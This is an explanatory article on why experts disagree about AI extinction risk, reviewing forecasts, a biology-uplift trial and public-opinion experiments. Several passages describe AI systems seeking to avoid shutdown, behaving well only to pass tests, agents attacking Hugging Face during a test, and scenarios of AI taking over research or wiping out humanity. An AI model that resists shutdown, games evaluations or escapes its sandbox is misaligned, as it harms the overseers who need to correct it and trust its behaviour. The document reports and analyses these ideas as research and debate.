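Some of these conditional estimates look unreliable. The organisers asked twice about "escalating warning shots", AI disasters that kill growing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if such disasters occurred was 37% in the ten-minute forecasts and 17% when participants spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version. The disasters could show that AI is dangerous, but they could also frighten governments into acting, and participants may have weighed these effects differently the second time.

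### Agreement over a thousand years

The two camps' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Because the organisers changed both the period and the harms, it's hard to know how much each change contributed. Broadening the harms probably wasn't enough to close the gap by itself, since the medians were 32% and 1% when the organisers kept the 2100 deadline and asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity.

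Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The concerned participants gave this an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many less common tasks would still need people. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the question might cover futures in which people happily defer to AI advisers that serve them well, so the two dates don't necessarily measure how soon each group expects danger.

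Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the dispute to assumptions that have little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, which sceptics considered a poor way to forecast anything. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

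### Unfamiliarity with safety research

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a simpler explanation, that many AI experts don't know the arguments about existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part, about two thirds of them academics.

He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew these concepts worried more. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (how to supervise systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

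Field found that respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool without goals of its own, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, advanced AI is more like a new species and will develop a drive to preserve itself. Many respondents held some beliefs from each cluster. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

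Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but the evidence is fairly weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people also have more reason to read about safety, so their concern could explain their knowledge. Most of the few safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey. When Field gave respondents short texts about AI to read, their opinions hardly changed. The adversarial collaboration is a stronger test, because its sceptics read the case for concern, discussed it for weeks and still gave a median estimate of 0.12%.

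### Taking recorded arguments apart

Experts who know the arguments could still disagree about facts, predictions or values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreement in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme that has featured many AI researchers. They first released the study, *Why They Disagree*, in December 2025.

Two language models broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The analysis then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, over 9,000 pairs in all, to find where the arguments contradicted each other. A root disagreement is one that would remain if the speakers resolved the others.

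| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Causes and forecasts made up a much larger share of the disagreements between optimists and pessimists than of their discussion overall. In one pairing, both experts assumed that extinction would be terrible but disagreed about the risk. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks the danger is negligible, argued that AI will improve gradually and that good AI systems will counter bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, argued that nobody can guarantee control of a system that rewrites itself, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt.

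One host chose all of these guests, and his interviews tend to be about science and technology, so the study may miss moral disagreements that would appear elsewhere. About three quarters of the conclusions in the whole corpus depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how well the models had classified the disagreements. The 9,000 pairs are also built from fewer than 200 conclusions, many from the same speakers, which Koçak and colleagues allowed for in their confidence intervals.

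Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreement about how far to trust a long theoretical argument was important, but none of the five labels covers it. Two people could find every premise plausible and still disagree about whether the conclusion should frighten anyone. The reasons guests give an interviewer may also differ from the ones that originally convinced them.

### Superintelligence soon, and hard to control

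People who hold the most alarming view begin with the speed of recent progress and the possibility that AI will soon do AI research itself. They argue that a system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so even a goal that looks harmless could bring it into conflict with people, without any hostility on its part. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour, and a model that behaves well only to pass its tests looks the same from outside as one that shares its developers' aims. Competition gives companies a reason to deploy a model before they can tell which kind it is.

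Yampolskiy goes further and argues that permanent control is impossible. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, while the software keeps changing itself.

The best reply is that a system may not seek power even if it would benefit from it. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but engineers choose what to build, and LeCun expects them to find and correct failures as AI gradually improves. Flying became very safe because engineers learned from crashes, though nobody guarantees that aircraft will never crash. Yampolskiy answers that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Much therefore depends on whether early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones for engineers to learn from them.

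### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, rather than in a sudden break. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but turning it into useful products and changing how organisations work takes longer. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until owners rebuilt them around it. Hospitals, banks and power companies have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators oversee them.

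Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system's intelligence matters less than the power people give it. Companies can restrict a system's access, monitor it and keep a person in charge of important decisions, much as they already do to protect computer networks from intruders. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure. They warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and might make society more fragile.

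The strongest objection is that dangerous uses don't depend on hospitals and banks adopting AI. AI companies can use their own models on the day they finish training them, and the most worrying use, automating AI research, takes place inside those companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without any wider adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the agents should never have been able to reach the internet, and that better isolation is an ordinary security measure. Their case is weaker if systems learn to defeat such measures faster than companies improve them.

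### Whether current methods can reach human level

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think that today's language models lack something essential. On Fridman's podcast in 2024, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes of data through the eyes, about fifty times as much as a large language model was then trained on. Text leaves out most of what a child learns about how objects behave, so he expects human-level AI to need to plan using models of the physical world. Marcus argues that neural networks generalise badly to situations unlike their training data. He regards language models' confident false statements as a symptom of this, and wants to combine neural networks with systems that reason by explicit rules.

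AI companies have since trained models on images and video, taught them to reason by having them practise on problems, and connected them to other software. Models have improved enormously, although critics can say that some of those changes are the kind they were asking for. The critics' claim about "current methods" is hard to test because those methods keep changing. METR's finding that models still do badly on research tasks that require judgement fits the critics' view, as does the gap between models' performance on benchmarks and in real work.

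Even if the critics are right about human-level AI, some dangers could come sooner. A system that can't do simple physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, might still help someone make a virus or take over computers. Thousands of well-funded researchers are also using AI to help them look for whatever idea is missing, and they could find it at any time.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

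Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote a 2024 essay called *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a well-tested theory of how it would, so a forecaster's figure is a personal judgement expressed as a number.

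A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Suppose a superforecaster gives 1% to events that really have a one in 10,000 chance. She overstates the risk a hundredfold, but this worsens her Brier score, a common measure that squares the error, by only about 0.0001 per question on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of a hundred such events happened, the record would still fit her 1% fairly well, so it would take several hundred such questions to expose the mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, college graduates' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked, which suggests that such mistakes are easy to make.

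Defenders of numerical estimates reply that governments have to decide anyway. A minister who does nothing about a danger is treating it as unlikely or unimportant, and a stated probability at least lets others examine that assumption. The crux calculation would have been impossible without numbers, and it showed that the two camps were mostly waiting for different evidence. But these uses don't make an estimate accurate enough for a cost-benefit analysis.

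How much accuracy a government needs depends on the decision. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy, because both were far too high. On that view, governments mainly need to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, and people's estimates are least reliable in that range.

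### Speed and danger

Expecting powerful AI soon and expecting it to cause disaster are separate beliefs. People hold them in every combination, though observers often assume that anyone who accepts one accepts the other, and that anyone who doubts one doubts both.

| | Expect little danger of extinction | Expect serious danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress | Ray Kurzweil | Evan Hubinger |
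| Slow progress | Narayanan and Kapoor | Stuart Russell, in 2019 |

Some experts do not fit the usual division between those who expect advanced AI soon and fear it and those who expect it later and worry less. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has predicted for decades that AI will reach human level by 2029. He acknowledges dangers but expects the technology to make people healthier, longer-lived and more intelligent. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, suggested in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that superintelligence might be eighty years away. He still wanted work on control to begin immediately, and pointed out that nobody would ignore an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Marcus doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but he signed the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause.

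The adversarial collaboration suggests that disagreement about how fast the economy will grow explains very little of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But when both groups assumed that it would, the sceptics' median risk was still only 0.5%, against 26% for the concerned group.

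How soon people expect superintelligence still affects what they want done. Russell's eighty years would leave time for research, trial and error, and treaties. Someone who agrees with him about the danger but expects superintelligence in three years may see no alternative to slowing down. A government that hears only what people request may therefore misjudge what they believe.

### Whether forecasts make a technology look inevitable

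Some critics of AI forecasting object that a predicted date for superintelligence can make its arrival sound like something people can prepare for but not prevent. They point to the history of computer chips. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. The semiconductor industry eventually planned its research around meeting that schedule, which probably helped the prediction come true.

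Fear of a rival's timetable can work in a similar way. Physicists who had fled Europe urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb because they believed Germany might build one first. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb was too remote to affect the war and gave up its leading role in the project. The Americans didn't know this and kept building theirs, and nearly all the scientists continued even after they learned that Germany had no bomb. A forecast that China or a competitor will soon have superintelligence could likewise push governments and companies to try to build it first, whether or not the forecast is right.

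Confident predictions don't make a technology unstoppable. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000. The country ended up with about 100 because costs rose, electricity demand grew more slowly than planners had assumed, and the public became less willing to accept the risks.

AI forecasters often leave out the possibility that people will decide to stop AI research. For example, the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence is conditional on nobody stopping the research, but readers can easily mistake that condition for a prediction.

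The opposite effect is also possible, because most people who publish alarming dates want governments to prove them wrong. Three of the concerned participants in 2023 lowered their estimates because officials had begun to take the risk seriously. Forecasters could show how much their forecasts depend on policy by publishing two dates, one assuming development continues at its present pace and another assuming governments restrict it.

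## What became of earlier dated warnings

Some of the dates people gave in 2023 have passed. Most of these predicted when AI would be able to do something dangerous, and tests can partly settle whether they were right. Mass death would be easier to notice than a new capability, but people could confirm the outcome of an extinction forecast only if it was wrong.

### Matt Clifford's two years

Clifford's two years ended on 5 June 2025. He had expected models to be able to help someone kill many people by then, and in some respects they were getting close. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Two weeks before the date, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, designed for models that could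 substantially help people with basic scientific training make biological and similar weapons. The company called this a precaution, because it hadn't shown that the model was that dangerous but couldn't rule it out.

By the end of the two years Clifford had mentioned, nobody had publicly attributed a mass-casualty event to AI. That counts against the newspapers that turned his date into a forecast of deaths, but not against Clifford, who hadn't made that forecast. Machines hadn't overtaken human intelligence either, though he had called two years the bullish end of the range for that. According to The Irish Times, he also wanted global regulation. Governments agreed on no binding global rules in those two years, so such rules can't explain why no catastrophe happened.

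Whether Clifford was right about the capability depends on how much help he meant. A model can do well on a written test without making an untrained person dangerous. The best evidence on that question is also relevant to a more detailed warning that Dario Amodei gave seven weeks after Clifford's interview.

### Dario Amodei's testimony

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether AI could supply specialist knowledge that is needed for a biological attack but can't be found on Google or in textbooks. He said the models of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing steps "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put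 in place".

Amodei's extrapolation started from three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times over three years. These figures suggest that models would improve a lot, but they don't show how much improvement a model would need before it could fill in every missing step, so Amodei had to rely on judgement for that.

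Amodei's testimony gives a conditional date for a capability and doesn't predict an attack. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his spoken version of the sentence without the condition. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his fear that this could happen "in as little as two years", which is only the early end of his range.

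That range ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Near its start, the leading companies did put guardrails in place. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in May 2025, and in July OpenAI began treating its newest system as "High" risk in biology, also as a precaution. These decisions show that both companies took the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence that the danger was real, since a company can adopt a precaution without knowing whether it is needed. Because of the guardrails, Amodei's condition was no longer met for those companies' products, so the absence of an attack is a poor test of his forecast. A better test would be to give people AI models without the guardrails and see what they could do.

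### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues came close to running that test in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks.

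| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The difference between the groups was not significant (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about three times in four.

People who used AI did better on some other measures. They had more success on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was significant across all participants. A higher share of them also reached each of 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single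 model.

So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it. But Amodei forecast that AI might fill in all the missing pieces, and 73 of the 77 people who had AI still failed. They also had an easier job than an attacker would, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and no one had to join the tasks into a complete project. The early end of his range was probably too early for novices using mid-2025 models.

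But he had warned about a wider group than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may get more from AI because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. They also caution against treating their result as a worst case. One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

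The trial ended in August 2025, so it can't test the rest of Amodei's range, and models have improved enormously since. Some 2026 findings by developers and their reviewers bear on another danger he described, increasingly autonomous AI systems, which he had listed as a long-term risk without a date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, as the blogger therandomarchivist reported in *2027*. Crossing such a threshold means a capability has arrived or may be near, and neither finding is evidence for or against Amodei's forecast about biology.

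### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario contains dozens of specific predictions, and in February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. This figure was averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

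AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, grew at 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction, because the originally published graph contained an error.

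The authors also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including one that AI could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. Their evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. The laboratory trial, published six days later, gives reason to doubt that this was enough. The authors may also have been generous in grading their own work. One reader gave a prediction about "frequently" updated models only a B or B-, because they had never defined the word. The authors acknowledged that another prediction, which they counted as a success, was already true before they published.

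A slower pace pushes back the scenario's later dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would take place 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. *AI 2027*'s adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030, because growth in computing power and staff was expected to slow.

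Nine months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project changed direction in an update published on 10 November 2026, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main findings. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by an amount that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI system that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like this at only about 4%.

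The new date relies heavily on one report about one company. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

In one of the scenario's endings, AI wipes out humanity by the middle of 2030. The February grades do not test this prediction, the scenario's most alarming, because they cover technology, business and the behaviour of AI models. A high grade would support the scenario's account of how the industry was developing, which is only the first part of its argument.

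### Forecasts of near-term progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included questions about nearer events, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
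| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both also overestimated progress in clean energy, so their error on AI wasn't simply pessimism about technology. In clean energy, for example, the amount of carbon captured from the air in 2024 was a small fraction of what either group had forecast.

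Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The more accurate participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The results therefore give little reason to put extra trust in anyone's extinction estimates, whether they were right or wrong about mathematics benchmarks.

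Later forecasts missed in both directions. In a survey about 2025, the median respondent expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but the best model got 81%. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts. In 2026, the surprises came from faster progress. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that its author had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, but now thinks they are about 20 times as long.

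Some bolder predictions failed. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates "mostly false". The same review records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. In November 2026, however, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. McLau was wrong about the date and the model, but anyone who concluded from his failure that such a proof was decades away would have been much more wrong.

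### What two quiet years can prove

A quiet period counts against people who expected a catastrophe during it, in proportion to how strongly they expected one. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction over a decade and another gives 0.1%, and both spread the risk evenly. The first thinks the chance of getting through two years is 0.9^(2/10), or 97.9%. The second puts it at 0.999^(2/10), or 99.98%. After two years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of

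0.9998 / 0.979 ≈ 1.02

After two years without a catastrophe, someone who had thought the worried person and the less worried person equally likely to be right would give the less worried one a 50.5% chance. A whole decade without a catastrophe would favour the less worried person by a factor of only 1.11. At these rates, it would take about 220 such years to favour that person by ten to one. If the worried person thinks most of the risk comes late in the decade, the first two years are even weaker evidence.

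Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against confident forecasts than against tentative ones. Someone who gave a 70% chance of catastrophe within three years gave only a 30% chance that nothing would happen. If nothing happened, and any conditions on the forecast had been met, the result would favour a sceptic's forecast by a factor of more than three. Few people who issue warnings have made a claim that strong, which makes their warnings easier to defend but harder to test.

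Questions about AI capabilities can show which forecasters are more accurate much sooner than questions about extinction can. On the tournament's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results had been independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. The true figure is smaller because general improvement in language models contributed to all four results. They are still far more informative than two years without an extinction, but only about how fast AI improves.

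### Markers that forecasters have named

Catastrophes are too rare to test anyone's estimate, so forecasters need to name events that should happen first. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check before the final date.

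The AI Futures Project has named several markers for its own scenario.

| Marker | Level in the scenario for 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | 1.9 times |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion |
| Length of coding task at 80% success | About three working weeks |

These markers can disagree. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is close to the first one. Progress on the last looks well behind schedule. If the 80% horizon was about four hours in March 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach about 19 hours by December, or half a working week. Someone who followed only one marker could conclude that the scenario was on schedule or that it had failed, depending on which one they chose. METR can't settle the matter with its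 older tasks, and the longer ones it introduced in November have little history to compare against.

Sceptics have made checkable predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The second prediction is a better test of the sceptical view, because many worried people also expect 2027 to pass without a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

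Most of these markers measure how capable or profitable AI is. The adversarial collaboration found that sceptics can accept rapid progress without becoming more worried, so a marker would have to involve dangerous behaviour or actual harm to change their minds.

### False alarms and successful warnings

Every date that passes without incident may make people take the next one less seriously. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, described Kokotajlo as having changed his mind after his project moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. Gary Marcus had called the original scenario a work of fiction. By November, Kokotajlo again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. He had reasons for each change, and he and his colleagues say the 2027 scenario was always faster than their median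 forecast. But someone who saw only the headlines could fairly ask why the latest date deserved more trust than the earlier ones.

Mowshowitz answers that past failures "are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. A misjudged date doesn't make AI safer. But most people can't inspect AI companies' internal models, so a forecaster's record is one of the few things they can use to judge a forecast. A series of missed dates is a good reason to widen the range around the next one, both earlier and later.

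A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Many computers stored years as two digits, and experts warned that they would malfunction when 2000 began. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been exaggerated. The sceptics' best evidence was that countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less, also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs could reply that those countries benefited from software that others had already fixed.

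The same kind of comparison would help with AI. If Amodei's warning prevented biological attacks, AI without safeguards should make people much more capable of carrying them out. It didn't appear to do that for novices in 2025, since the trial's participants mostly failed even with the models' classifiers switched off. Safeguards therefore probably weren't the main thing stopping untrained people that year. The case that the warning worked would be much stronger if a trial with newer models found, for example, that 40% of people succeeded with unprotected AI and 5% with protected AI.

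Evidence from outside the laboratory would also help. Amodei worried that bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model or repurpose an open-source one, all of which would bypass a company's filters. If equally capable models without safeguards were widely available for several years and nobody managed to misuse them, the warning would look like a false alarm. Records of blocked requests would support the view that the warning was justified, but only if some of the people making them had the intent and the means to carry out an attack. The timing of each safeguard matters too. Mowshowitz reported in late November 2026 that there was now a national policy on screening orders for genetic material, but a policy that new can't explain why there was no attack before July.

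The forecasts for 2027 could soon raise the same problem. If AI companies slow down and no system takes over AI research that year, critics will say that the AI Futures Project was wrong again, and the project will say that its forecast assumed no slowdown. Outsiders could judge between them if the companies had let a group like METR record, before the slowdown began, how fast their internal models were improving and what share of the research AI was doing. METR has done this once, at Anthropic, but the company made redactions to avoid helping other AI developers, and these limit what outsiders can check.

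## Experiments on how the public and legislators react to extinction warnings

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction hope to win support for safeguards, while some critics fear that these warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Researchers have run experiments to test for both effects, mostly with members of the public and much less often with politicians.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

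In June 2023, a few weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Part of the editorial's objection is that, if people can only worry about so much, someone who starts to fear extinction will care less about biased algorithms or misinformation.

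*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

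Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential risk headlines changed the ratings, with P values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 or 2 (3,000 people each) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
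| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by a single point. Only the fall of 0.42 in the last row supports the distraction charge, and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The published figures imply a 95% range for Study 3 from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as Study 2 suggested looks unlikely.

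In Study 3, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They also rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which suggests they may not have been picturing everyone's death.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make people less concerned about present harms. But participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the extra attention hasn't taken resources from work on present harms. Settling the question would require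 comparing grants, bills and news coverage before and after extinction became a mainstream topic, and estimating what would have happened anyway.

### Whether a nearer date raises support for action

No published experiment seems to have given different people different dates for extinction. The closest is a study of job losses that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the main results. Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, dated 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date.

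Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about job loss. They also didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three dates, reading any forecast increased concern about unemployment but had no effect on policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable.

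A near date is more urgent but harder to believe, and these effects could cancel out. The date may also not have surprised many participants, who took the survey in March 2024. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023 the median American guess, excluding those who said "never", was AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. Someone who already expected AGI in 2025 had little reason to be alarmed by a forecast for 2026. But *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish study, found that the public's predictions varied widely and questioned how well informed those predictions were.

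The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of eight percentage points but would usually miss a difference of three points.

The result may not carry over to extinction. A basic income or retraining can help people after they lose their jobs, but a policy against extinction has to work beforehand, so a near deadline ought to matter more. Still, the result fits Zhang's earlier work. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises three experiments in which telling people about workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

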